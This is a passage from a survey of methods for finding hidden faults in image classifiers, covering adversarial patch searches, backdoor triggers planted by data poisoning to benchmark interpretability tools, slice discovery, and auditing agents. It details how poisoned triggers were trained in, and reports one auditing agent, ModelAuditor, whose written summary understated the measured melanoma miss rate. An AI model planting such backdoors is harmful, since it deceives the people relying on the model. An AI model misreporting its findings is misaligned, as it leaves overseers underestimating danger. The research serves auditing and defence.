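The search can also miss a feature that the collection does contain. The researchers tested this with planted faults, which are trained into a network on purpose so that the right answer is known. They fine-tuned ResNet18 so that each of four small pictures would cause a particular error when pasted into photographs of one class, then added the four pictures to the collection. Only the 300 most similar images go on to screening. Of the four pictures, only the clownfish was screened, ranking 63rd. The strawberry ranked 2,592nd, the green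 star 2,899th and the smiley face 36,106th. For the strawberry, the program returned goldfish of a similar colour instead. In a 2023 version of the test, Casper and colleagues recovered two of the four. Screening 3,000 images in the first test would have included the strawberry and the star, but not the smiley face, and would have taken ten times the work.

Sometimes the filter against the intended label lets the wrong images through. In an attack meant to make hippopotamuses look like Indian elephants, the program returned pictures of African elephants. They passed the filter because the target's confidence in "African elephant" was high enough to push "Indian elephant" out of its ten most likely labels. An overseer learns nothing from these pictures about how the target classifies hippopotamuses.

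In the remaining two cases, the images fooled the classifier, but the person couldn't interpret them. The ten images that made damselflies look like dragonflies had no visible theme. In the images that made a redbone look like a vizsla, another breed of brown dog, several features recurred: brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Looking at the images isn't enough to tell which of these matters, so someone would have to vary one at a time, for instance by pasting in a brown animal against grass and then the same animal against a plain background.

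### Why more synthetic patches barely helped

Training the synthetic patches takes up most of SNAFUE's running time, so Casper and colleagues tested how many it needs. They ran attacks on 100 random pairs of classes with between 4 and 64 synthetic patches each, and measured the average success of the final ten natural images. The number of synthetic patches made little difference, but screening more natural images improved the results.

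They think the cause is that most of the patches for a given pair exploit the same weakness. The training doesn't reward a patch for differing from the others, so each run tends to settle on whichever feature lowers the loss most easily. The later steps narrow the search further. Keeping the ten strongest of 30 patches favours the main weakness again, and the weight $w_j$ suppresses the numbers on which the patches disagree. In the small example, only patch C had a high third number, and the weighting erased it. If brick walls really had made envelopes look like cartons, only patch C would have shown it, and the search would have discarded this evidence as noise.

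This suits someone who wants one strong example, because a few patches are enough. But an overseer who has seen ten cat patches still doesn't know what else makes the classifier predict "carton", and running the search again with more patches would probably return more cats.

The evidence for redundancy is indirect, though. The experiment measured average success and did not count distinct faults, so a second, weaker one could have appeared among the 64 patches and then been left out of the final ten. Also, most random pairs of classes are unrelated, and natural images rarely work on those pairs however many patches the program trains.

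Casper and colleagues suggest training patches to be diverse. In 2023 they tried fine-tuning the generator so that it would produce a range of patches instead of one at a time. This makes patches easy to produce and screen, but doesn't by itself reward variety.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes a larger search that addresses both the redundancy and the small collection. It looks for pictures that cause vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, to answer "yes" when asked whether an absent object is visible. For each object, a language model writes 50 different prompts for misleading scenes. The program turns each prompt into a picture and uses gradients to adjust it until the target model answers "yes" while a separate object detector finds no such object. It then retrieves similar real photographs from a web-scale collection, keeps those that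 also cause the error, and checks whether their nearest neighbours do too.

Starting from 50 different scenes gives the search 50 chances to find different weaknesses. For one model, PaliGemma, searching with the written prompts alone produced 1,892 clusters of misleading photographs, and searching with the adjusted pictures produced 3,895. When the object was a dam, the prompts led mainly to waterfalls and other water, while the adjusted pictures also led to cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. Across three models and 380 objects, Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 clusters. A human check of part of the results found that 5.2% of the photographs did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors were real. They still say that complete coverage is impossible, partly because some kinds of image are rare even in the large collection they searched.

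In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead seek variety through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. As training goes on, their program generates questions that test finer visual details and new combinations of skills.

### Replacing the human reader

In a revised version of their paper, Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the last step. They captioned each of the ten images from an attack with BLIP, an image-captioning network. They then gave the captions to ChatGPT, which at the time ran on GPT-3.5, and asked for one summary of what all or most of the images had in common.

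This worked for the cats and the children. For the black and white birds, the summary was "Images of birds in various settings and poses", which leaves out the colouring that presumably caused the error. For the red and orange cars, the summary mentioned vehicles but no colour. ChatGPT found no common theme in the images with parallel lines. The researchers concluded that a person was clearly better at the task.

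The procedure had two weaknesses. A caption usually names the main object, so it may leave out a colour or pattern that all ten images share, and the language model then never receives that information. The model also had nothing to compare the captions with, and without ordinary pictures of birds for contrast, there is no reason to mention that these birds are black and white. Summarising sets of images was a recognised problem at the time. *Describing Sets of Images with Textual-PCA* (2022) notes that people easily name the common theme of a set, while captioning methods applied to a whole set can produce phrases such as "cat dog".

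A year later, *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) dealt with both weaknesses. Its program, VisDiff, captions images from two sets, asks GPT-4 what is truer of the first set than of the second, and uses CLIP to check each proposed difference against the images. On the hardest pairs, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, its first answer scored 61% and the best of its first five scored 80%. The score for the first answer fell to 31% when Dunlap and colleagues checked the proposals against captions instead of images, so captions were apparently good enough for suggesting differences but not for testing them.

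A description that separates two sets of images may still miss the cause of the error. In the redbone attack, "brown animals on grass" could be true of most of the ten images even if only the noses mattered. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a language model tools for running experiments. The agent proposes a feature that a vision model might depend on and tests it by generating and editing pictures. After reaching a conclusion, it generates new pictures with and without the feature and compares the vision model's scores. If the scores don't differ enough, it revises the description and starts again. In one case, the agent had concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings, but the new pictures showed that the model relied on a child playing with the bear.

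Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 vision models with planted faults, and it predicted their behaviour better than earlier agents that never checked their conclusions. It also found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. Like SNAFUE, however, it tends to stop at the first weakness. It identified both features in four cases out of five when a model needed them together, but in only one out of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped looking once it had a description that worked. It also did worse on faults that ran against common associations, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly when a man wore the apron. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent's expectations limit which explanations it tests.

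## Testing whether the examples help people find faults, 2023 onward

Someone who looks at ten pictures of cats will probably conclude that cats cause the error. If the fault arose by itself during training, nobody can check that conclusion against a known cause, so a method could keep producing persuasive but misleading pictures without anyone noticing. In 2023, Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by planting faults with triggers they had chosen, the triggers being the features that set off each error. They showed people the pictures that various search methods had produced from the faulty network and counted how many people identified the trigger.

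A planted fault makes a fair test because it has a known answer and an ordinary test set can't reveal it. One trigger was a small smiley face that made the classifier label almost any photograph "bullfrog". Ordinary test photographs don't have that smiley face pasted into them, so a developer could run the whole test set without setting off the fault. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points after the faults were planted, which might make a developer suspicious but wouldn't identify the trigger or the wrong label it produces.

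### Twelve faults of three kinds

Casper and colleagues used data poisoning to plant the faults in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They tampered with a small part of the training data, then fine-tuned the network on the result. For patch faults, they pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training photographs and changed the label. For style faults, they redrew the whole photograph in the texture of another image, such as a jaguar's fur. For natural-object faults, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained a particular object, such as a fork, and changed only the labels.

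| Kind of fault | Trigger and resulting label | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley face: bullfrog; clownfish: albatross; green star on a wallet: orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf: goose | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar: vizsla; elephant skin: ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank: ruler; wood grain on a ladle: capuchin monkey | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork: cicada; apple: bucket; sandwich: mobile phone; doughnut: spoonbill | 31–43% |

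Half of the patch and style faults work only on one class of object. The green star should make the network label a wallet "orangutan" without changing its labels for other objects. To teach it this, the researchers matched each altered wallet picture with a picture of another object that had the star but kept its correct label. These faults depend on a combination of features, like the cat and the envelope.

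Casper and colleagues consider the natural-object faults the most realistic. A network learns to associate forks with cicadas in much the same way as any ImageNet classifier learns to associate forks with food.

### Highlighting the trigger in a photograph

The most widely studied tools for explaining image classifiers are saliency methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Casper and colleagues ran 16 of these methods on 100 photographs with patch triggers pasted in, using a ResNet50 and a VGG19, and measured how closely the highlighted area matched the trigger's position. This test gave the methods an advantage, because an overseer looking for an unknown fault usually has no picture that contains the trigger.

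The test used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network, as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat it. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. No people took part, so the test measured whether the highlight fell in the right place, and a viewer might still have misread a correctly placed highlight.

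### What a thousand people recognised

Feature synthesis methods don't need a photograph with the trigger, because they build pictures that push the network towards a chosen label. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which adjusts a picture until it strongly activates either the output for the wrong label or units deeper inside the network. Another, TABOR, came from security research on reconstructing planted triggers. The other four were the pixel patches of Brown and colleagues, the generated patches of 2021, the variant of the 2021 method that fine-tunes the image generator, and SNAFUE. Each method produced 100 pictures per fault, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss.

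They then surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine together. For each fault, participants chose which of eight options the pictures most resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning, to make the choice moderately difficult. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time. The two methods based on generated patches, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualisation did best on average, while TABOR and two other versions of feature visualisation showed no convincing success. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger had guessed evenly among the eight options, the share $p$ of answers that came from real recognition would be about 42%:

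$$p+\frac{1-p}{8}=0.49 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.42$$

No method worked for the style faults. One reason may be that several methods build a small patch, whereas a style trigger changes the texture of the whole picture and has no object to recognise.

People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Different methods succeeded on different faults, and Casper and colleagues could not predict which would work on a given fault. They recommend using several tools together.

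They also gave the same questions to CLIP, which chose the option whose embedding was closest to that of the pictures. People were more accurate and more consistent. CLIP is a 2021 model, though, so current models might do much better.

After looking at the pictures, people could pick the trigger from a list of eight about four times as often as they would have by chance. An overseer has a harder task, because real faults don't come with a list of options. The task was also easier in the study because each method searched for the label that the researchers had planted. An overseer who didn't know which label to suspect would have to search all 1,000 and, at ten pictures per label, look through 10,000 pictures.

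### How far to trust the score

Casper and colleagues warn that multiple choice can make a failed method look successful. TABOR's pictures were essentially noise, but for some faults the noise may have looked slightly more like the right answer than like the other seven options. People who had to choose an answer would then have chosen correctly without learning anything. A survey using pictures from a network without the faults would have shown how often this happens and provided a better baseline than the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

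Another limit is that there were only twelve faults. With 100 people per survey, the standard error for any one fault is at most 5 percentage points, but the methods might have ranked differently on another twelve.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because poisoning tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label. But the benchmark is stricter than real debugging in one respect, because it counted only the planted fault, while finding any fault in a real network is useful. A method that discovered another feature the network wrongly treats as evidence of a cicada would have received no credit. Casper and colleagues therefore say it isn't clear how strongly a poor score should count against a tool.

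### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four natural-object faults that the researchers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes how these became part of a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. In one challenge, entrants tried to beat the 49% record on the twelve known faults, again with 100 people answering multiple-choice questions. Yun's team set a new record by modifying the method that fine-tunes an image generator.

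In the other challenge, entrants knew the wrong label for each secret fault and had to name the trigger, using any method and without a list of options. The four triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Nicolson, who worked alone, each named all four. Two other entries named three. Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, named only the spoon.

For the label "punching bag", Nguyen guessed boxing gloves, but the correct answer was a potted plant. Boxing gloves probably appear beside punching bags in ImageNet photographs, so SNAFUE may have found an association the network really had learned. Tagade and Rumbelow, who named three triggers, had a similar difficulty. Their method looks for varied pictures that the network associates with a label, and they found that strong natural features tended to hide subtler ones such as the planted triggers.

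Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, works with words instead of pictures. It trains a small layer to convert CLIP's embedding of a word into a direction in the target network's latents. It then uses gradients to calculate how much a shift in that direction would raise the output for a given label. The words with the largest effect would mostly be ordinary associations, so TextCAVs runs the same calculation on a normal ImageNet classifier and keeps the words to which the faulty network is more sensitive.

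Yun's team also compared the faulty network with a normal one, so both entries that named all four triggers relied on a copy without the faults. A developer has such a copy when the suspected fault came from fine-tuning, because the earlier version still exists. But a fault from the original training, such as the confusion of envelopes and cartons, is in every copy.

The competition showed that specialists who know which label to investigate can name an unknown trigger unaided, which is closer to an overseer's task than the survey was. However, these specialists had built the methods, and members of the public answered only multiple-choice questions. People still could not identify style faults. The competition report by Casper and colleagues suggests that current methods may be unable to depict such triggers clearly, or that the triggers may be too hard for untrained people to interpret.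 Researchers have since planted faults in chatbots as well, as in *AuditBench* (2026), where an AI agent guesses the fault.

### Attacks that people can redraw

People can't be sure that the feature they recognise in a generated patch is what causes the error. Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, avoided this problem by searching for attacks simple enough to copy by hand. Their program draws one or three thin black curves on a photograph. Four control points set each curve's shape, and the program uses gradients to move them until the classifier gives a wrong label. It shifts the drawing slightly throughout the search so that the attack will still work when someone copies it imprecisely. Once the attack works, the program tries to make the curves cover less of the photograph.

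The targets were two classifiers trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. With three curves, the program made a ResNet-50 misclassify 247 of 400 photographs. Twenty people then copied the successful drawings freehand on their own computers and tablets, and the ResNet-50 still misclassified 208 of the 247 copies (84%). The second classifier, a ViT-B/32, misclassified 171 photographs with the program's curves and 131 of the 171 freehand copies (77%).

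A freehand copy can't reproduce exact pixel values, so the visible curves must have caused these errors. People could therefore recreate these attacks by hand, which was impossible with the pixel-level attacks of the 2010s. But they were copying a drawing from a screen, and nobody asked them to explain it or predict another failure.

Nara and Matsui wrote the descriptions themselves. They looked through the successful copies for rules, such as "three small circles on a helicopter make the classifier label it an airplane", and drew new doodles on other photographs to test them. The helicopter rule worked on new helicopters. A single curve on a leopard's body produced the label "mayfly", and a line across a wrench produced "umbrella". This is the right kind of test, but they show selected successes and give no success rate for any rule. They also did not compare these doodles with arbitrary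 scribbles, which might sometimes fool the classifier too.

Curves can fool a classifier because of what they cover, rather than their shape. In one case, curves drawn over a crab made the classifier label it an "ant". Nara and Matsui used a saliency method to see which area the classifier relied on, and found that the curves had covered the part of the crab it normally used, leaving one leg that looked like an ant's. Someone who saw only the doodle might have looked for an ant in the curves. The rules also apply mainly to one network, since fewer than 30% of the hand-drawn attacks on either classifier fooled the other.

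### Descriptions that fit the pictures but not the model

Some slice discovery tools, which cluster a model's errors, leave the user to describe each cluster. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions are true, using naturally occurring errors instead of planted ones.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in everyday photographs and applied two grouping algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to photographs of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. As a baseline, they also made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw twelve groups of 20 photographs, without knowing where each group came from. For each group, they described where they thought the model did badly and marked the photographs that fitted their description.

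To check a description, Johnson and colleagues collected up to 40 photographs that matched it, whether or not the model had got them wrong. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
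|---|---|
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino helped people significantly more than random errors did. People using it named a real weakness about three times in four, compared with about one time in three for people shown random errors. That is a large gain for a fairly simple tool, but more than a quarter of the descriptions were still wrong. A developer who acted on a wrong description could spend months collecting, for example, photographs of snow for a model that already handled snow well.

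People had no good way to tell which of their descriptions were wrong. Descriptions of groups from either algorithm were correct 61% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when they fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group. The study was small, so there may be a weak relationship between fit and correctness, but a neat-looking group did not guarantee a correct description.

Johnson and colleagues think the reason is that the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 20% of all giraffes, and also 20% of giraffes behind trees. Given 100 photographs of giraffes behind trees, an algorithm can put the 20 misses in one group. "Fails on giraffes behind trees" describes every photograph in that group, but it is false as a description of the model. The model recognizes the giraffes in the other 80 photographs, and it misses giraffes behind trees no more often than giraffes in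 general.

People also described the same pictures differently. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three gave different descriptions. Several students said they would have liked to test their descriptions on more photographs.

Later work has been uneven on this point. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that collects all the examples matching a written description so a developer can check the description before acting on it. *HiBug2* (2025) introduces a newer grouping tool and reports a user study in which four practitioners compared it with its predecessor. All four preferred the new tool on every criterion, but preference is weak evidence when people can't tell a true description from a false one.

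### Do people get better at predicting failures?

Very few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, have compared how well people predict a model's failures with and without machine-found examples. The closest studies mostly teach people written patterns and measure somewhat different things.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran one of the better controlled experiments, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. People looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with the help of an AI detector. One group first took short lessons on the kinds of photograph where they should rely on the detector and the kinds where they should ignore it. A program had found these kinds by comparing human and AI errors, and a language model had described them. People who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had only the detector.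 With 50 people in each group, the difference was only just significant. Similar lessons did not help people answer multiple-choice exam questions with the language model GPT-3.5 (74.4% against 75.0%).

The exam result may partly reflect what the experiment measured. A person can know that a model is bad at algebra and still get an algebra question wrong because they are bad at algebra too. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore reused the exam questions and lessons but asked people only whether they would rely on the model for each question. Twenty people answered the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, and 18 of them got better at anticipating the model's failures.

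This is the most direct evidence that people can learn from machine-found failure patterns, but it is weaker than the figure of 18 out of 20 suggests. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. When a question matched none of the lessons, people were supposed to answer that they were uncertain. Accuracy on these questions rose from zero to 63%, so part of the overall gain may come from learning when to give that answer.

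The lessons also made people worse at anticipating failures in some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, and it also fell for machine learning, statistics and anatomy. Stringham and colleagues think that on moral scenarios, people applied a lesson that the model was good at sociology, which looks similar but is a different subject. A true description can therefore mislead people who can't tell where it stops applying.

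Stronger models may have fewer patterns of error for people to learn. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by skill and looked for skills where a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. They found one for the stronger GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%, so learning it would leave a person unprepared for almost nine in ten of the model's errors. Both models are now old, and sorting the problems into narrower skills might reveal more patterns.

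Seeing errors seems to teach people how much to use a system, which is less useful than knowing where it fails. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people work on diagrams with an AI tool that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether people respond differently when the pattern of errors is easy to learn.

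Other studies measure whether people find more failures when a program helps them. In a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, 40 people tested vision systems with and without suggestions from AdaVision, and found testing easier with the suggestions. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that 11 human red-teamers worked more effectively when they could interact with an automated red-teamer.

In the largest recent study of this kind, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 people to look for failures in AI shopping assistants, once alone and once with AI agents that suggested scenarios, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents, the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. The study doesn't show that people learned anything they could use without the agents. Some suggestions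 also narrowed what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change.

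## Searching over written descriptions of images, 2022 onward

Most of the searches described so far begin with images that fool a classifier, then a person or program tries to describe what the images share. These descriptions are often wrong, so *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) starts with words instead. It gives every image readable tags, then looks for small combinations of tags that are associated with errors.

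Text-to-image models allow the same reversal without a fixed collection of images. The program searches over sentences, an image model generates a picture from each one, and the target classifier labels the result. If the classifier keeps failing on pictures of "a fly on a flower", the prompt already describes the failure. The program can then test that description by generating more pictures, or change one word and check whether the errors stop.

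### Drawing a fly on a flower

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their generator was the image model Imagen, and a captioning model called Flamingo wrote the descriptions. For flies, the search goes as follows:

1. Draw many pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and record how often the classifier gets them wrong.
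2. Sort the errors by wrong label, such as "bee", and group similar pictures.
3. Caption the pictures in a group, and combine the sentences that best fit the whole group into one description.
4. Draw new pictures from that description and measure the failure rate again.
5. Try each sentence alone, drop adjectives, and keep a short version that still causes errors.

The description for flies at first included a blurred background and a yellow flower. The last step reduced it to "it is on a flower".

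| Picture | Wrong label | Rate without the detail | Rate with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, on a flower | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat, green background | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

The flower makes the error about 500 times as likely, but the classifier still labels fewer than one in a hundred of these flies "bee". The fly description gets only 0.007 on the difference score used earlier for the cat and the envelope. Measuring errors this rare also takes many pictures. The baseline for Persian cats alone took 9.1 million.

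Wiles and colleagues found higher error rates among another 36 pairs of labels, for which they defined error more loosely. The classifier labelled 42% of pictures of white, fluffy feather boas "Maltese dog" and 75% of pictures of white envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball". These two figures are probably based on a few dozen pictures at most, because the program stops generating pictures once it has collected enough errors.

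To check whether the failures depended on Imagen, the researchers repeated the fly test with another image model, DALL-E 2. The classifier labelled none of the 30 images of plain flies "bee", but it gave that label to nine of the 30 images of flies on flowers. With real photographs from a web search, the count rose only from zero to two out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

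Wiles and colleagues also collected about 100 web photographs for each of the 36 further descriptions and ran five ResNet-50s on them. The expected wrong label appeared for only six of the 36 pairs. They suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal the other errors. That is plausible for rare errors, but a 42% failure rate on feather boas should have produced about 40 errors in 100 photographs. Perhaps the web search returned unsuitable pictures, or the five networks don't make the same error. The error may also depend on how Imagen generates feather boas.

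### From single errors to written patterns

Tong and colleagues used written descriptions to find faults in the image models themselves. Their program MultiMon targets CLIP's text encoder, which many image models used to encode prompts. It searches two large collections of sentences for pairs that have nearly the same CLIP embedding but different meanings according to a second language network. If two such sentences lead to the same picture, the picture must be wrong for at least one of them. The search therefore needs no correct answers, and it doesn't have to generate any images.

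MultiMon prompts GPT-4 to describe the general kinds of failure shown by 150 of these pairs. GPT-4 then writes new pairs to test each description. Tong and colleagues obtained 14 descriptions, including failures to represent negation, number and position. For 12 of the descriptions, CLIP embedded at least half of the new pairs as near-duplicates.

They also checked whether near-duplicate embeddings led to wrong pictures. Two of the researchers judged pictures from four image models without knowing which sentence pairs came from MultiMon and which came from a version that started with random pairs. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of the others.

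Most of what MultiMon found came from the errors it had collected, rather than from GPT-4 repeating known weaknesses of CLIP from its training data. When Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 for failure patterns without showing it any errors, it named only two of the 14, and its descriptions produced near-duplicates 29% of the time.

A user can direct MultiMon towards a particular use by restricting the sentences it searches. For self-driving cars, it produced five failure patterns, four of which yielded near-duplicates more than 95% of the time.

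### A person at the controls

AdaVision, a testing tool from Gao and colleagues, also starts from written descriptions, but it retrieves real photographs instead of generating images. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and the program uses CLIP to fetch matching photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images, and runs the target model on them. The user then marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic. Next, the program blends the embedding of the topic with the embeddings of up to three on-topic photographs, preferably failures, and fetches photographs close to the blend.

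Each round moves the search towards photographs that resemble earlier failures. The user can rewrite the topic as the pattern becomes clearer, and GPT-3 suggests new topics based on those that have produced the most failures.

The 40 people in the experiment tested an ImageNet classifier, Google's commercial object detector or an image-captioning model. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with an ordinary search of the same collection. Twelve people found at least two distinct bugs with AdaVision, but only one did with the ordinary search.

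Gao and colleagues then compared AdaVision's descriptions with automatic captions for error clusters from Domino, the grouping algorithm that Johnson and colleagues later tested with students. They labelled 50 new photographs matching each description. The ImageNet classifier failed on 28% of the photographs matching AdaVision's descriptions and 7% to 9% of those matching Domino's. The comparison left out Domino captions that were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object, which made up a third of the captions from one captioning method and more than three-fifths from the other. Some sensible captions also predicted failures poorly. For example, the classifier failed on only 10% of new photographs of a woman sitting on a chair with a broom.

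Gao and colleagues attribute AdaVision's advantage over Domino to the person, who sees how the target handles more photographs and corrects the description. But AdaVision's users could also search five billion photographs, while Domino had only ImageNet's validation set, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from human judgement and how much from the larger collection.

### Agents that draw their own tests

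A program can also examine more images before producing a description. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent based on GPT-4V, a language model that could read images. A user asks a question about a model, such as when a classifier fails to recognise Labradors. MAIA writes short programs that fetch, generate or edit images and run the model being studied on them, then uses the results to choose its next experiment.

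MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one unit in a vision network. The photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed people in formal clothes. MAIA proposed facial expressions, chins and neckties as explanations, then added a bow tie to a picture of a face, which increased the unit's response. MAIA also tested a whole classifier and found that the classifier was likely to mislabel black Labradors.

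Rott Shaham and colleagues scored MAIA's descriptions of units by having GPT-4 write prompts for pictures that should or shouldn't activate each unit. DALL-E 3 generated the pictures, and the researchers measured the unit's response. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than descriptions from a method that ran no experiments, and often as well as descriptions from human experts who used the same tools.

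MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis or drew conclusions from very few pictures. One precaution was to let it get a description of the results from a fresh copy of GPT-4V that hadn't been given the hypothesis. Rott Shaham and colleagues still concluded that MAIA needed human steering.

The later self-checking agent from Li and colleagues usually needed only two to four rounds of testing and revision. It did better than the best of ten separate MAIA-style runs, so revising a description helped more than starting again from scratch each time. It also found that CLIP relies on traditional laboratory settings to recognise scientists.

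An agent that chooses freely may keep testing the same idea. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) combines an agent with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses past results to estimate the risk of failure for untested descriptions and the uncertainty of each estimate. A person lists categories and options, and the agent picks one option from each category to form a description. In some steps, the statistical model overrides the agent's choice.

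Martin and colleagues first tested the search on a classifier of coloured digits, leaving some examples out of its training data to create known gaps. The search worked much better when the missing examples shared a digit or a colour than when they were ten random combinations of the two. They then tested a system that detects nearby aircraft, using GPT-4o to draw scenes from 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. Letting the agent choose when to consult the statistical model worked significantly worse than the overrides, partly because the agent could repeat tests.

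With a fixed list, an overseer can see what share of the combinations the search has tried. But the search will never test a cause that isn't on the list, such as a dirty lens.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) uses a standard statistical method to reduce the number of pictures such a list requires. Seven factors with two options each, such as day or night, give 128 combinations, but a balanced set of eight pictures is enough for a rough estimate of each factor's effect. A set this small can't separate the effect of one factor from the joint effect of two others, so it could mislead an overseer about faults that depend on a combination of factors.

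*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent that alters real medical images instead of generating new ones. It asks where the target will be used, then chooses from a catalogue of changes such as dimmer light, blur and zoom. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs under $0.50. In one test, Kuhn and Buettner told the agent that rural clinics would photograph skin with smartphones. It found that modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas the target detected from 59% to 47%. The target also did worse on photographs from other hospitals, although these differed in framing and background as well as lighting.

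According to ModelAuditor's written summary, the target would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but its measured detection rate of 47% means it would miss more than half. An overseer who read only the summary would have underestimated the danger, even though the measurement was available.

### When the picture doesn't match the sentence

If an image model draws the wrong thing, the search can record a failure even though the classifier was right. Wiles and colleagues asked Imagen for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, and it drew the lemon but no visible saltshaker. Of the 2,000 Imagen pictures they checked, 3.95% didn't show the requested object, and 1.45% didn't even show one from the same family.

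An error rate of 1.45% is low, but it is twice the rate at which the classifier labelled flies on flowers "bee". Let $g$ be the share of pictures that the image model draws wrongly, $f$ the classifier's failure rate on correct drawings, and $w$ the share of wrong drawings that the search counts as failures. The measured failure rate is then

$$m=(1-g)\,f+g\,w$$

If $g$ and $w$ are the same with and without the flower, wrong drawings add the same amount to both rates and can't create a difference between them. But mentioning a flower could make Imagen more likely to draw a bee, since many photographs of insects on flowers show bees. If it drew a bee for one in every 140 of these prompts, a perfect classifier would appear to fail about 0.7% of the time, almost exactly the published rate. The best evidence against this explanation is that the classifier labelled two out of 30 real flies "bee".

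MultiMon's results suggest that drawing errors also limit which explanations an agent can test. An image model that ignores negation can't reliably draw a fly that is *not* on a flower, and one that confuses numbers can't be used to test whether a classifier is sensitive to them. MAIA drew its pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the image models in which Tong and colleagues found these failures. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found more than 247,000 groups of errors in the same model and linked them to scarce training data. The model's drawings are therefore probably least reliable for unusual scenes, which ordinary test sets also tend to miss. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes and Goldblum (2025) report that newer image models, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, still often get the number or colour of objects wrong.

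Automatic checks can remove many of these false failures. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) test models that answer questions about pictures. Their program alters the picture, the question or both, and discards alterations that probably change the right answer. A judge then checks the remaining candidates. According to human labels, 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures the judge confirmed were real, so an overseer should still expect about 5% to 11% to be false. Using real photographs avoids drawing errors, but CLIP's retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex, and AdaVision's users had to mark unsuitable results themselves.

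These checks don't help with faults that are hard to put into words. The classifier mistook one of Imagen's crayfish for a chainlink fence, for a reason that Wiles and colleagues could see immediately but found hard to describe briefly. Flamingo's caption described an orange crayfish with two antennae, facing the camera. The classifier would probably not make the same error on new pictures generated from that caption.

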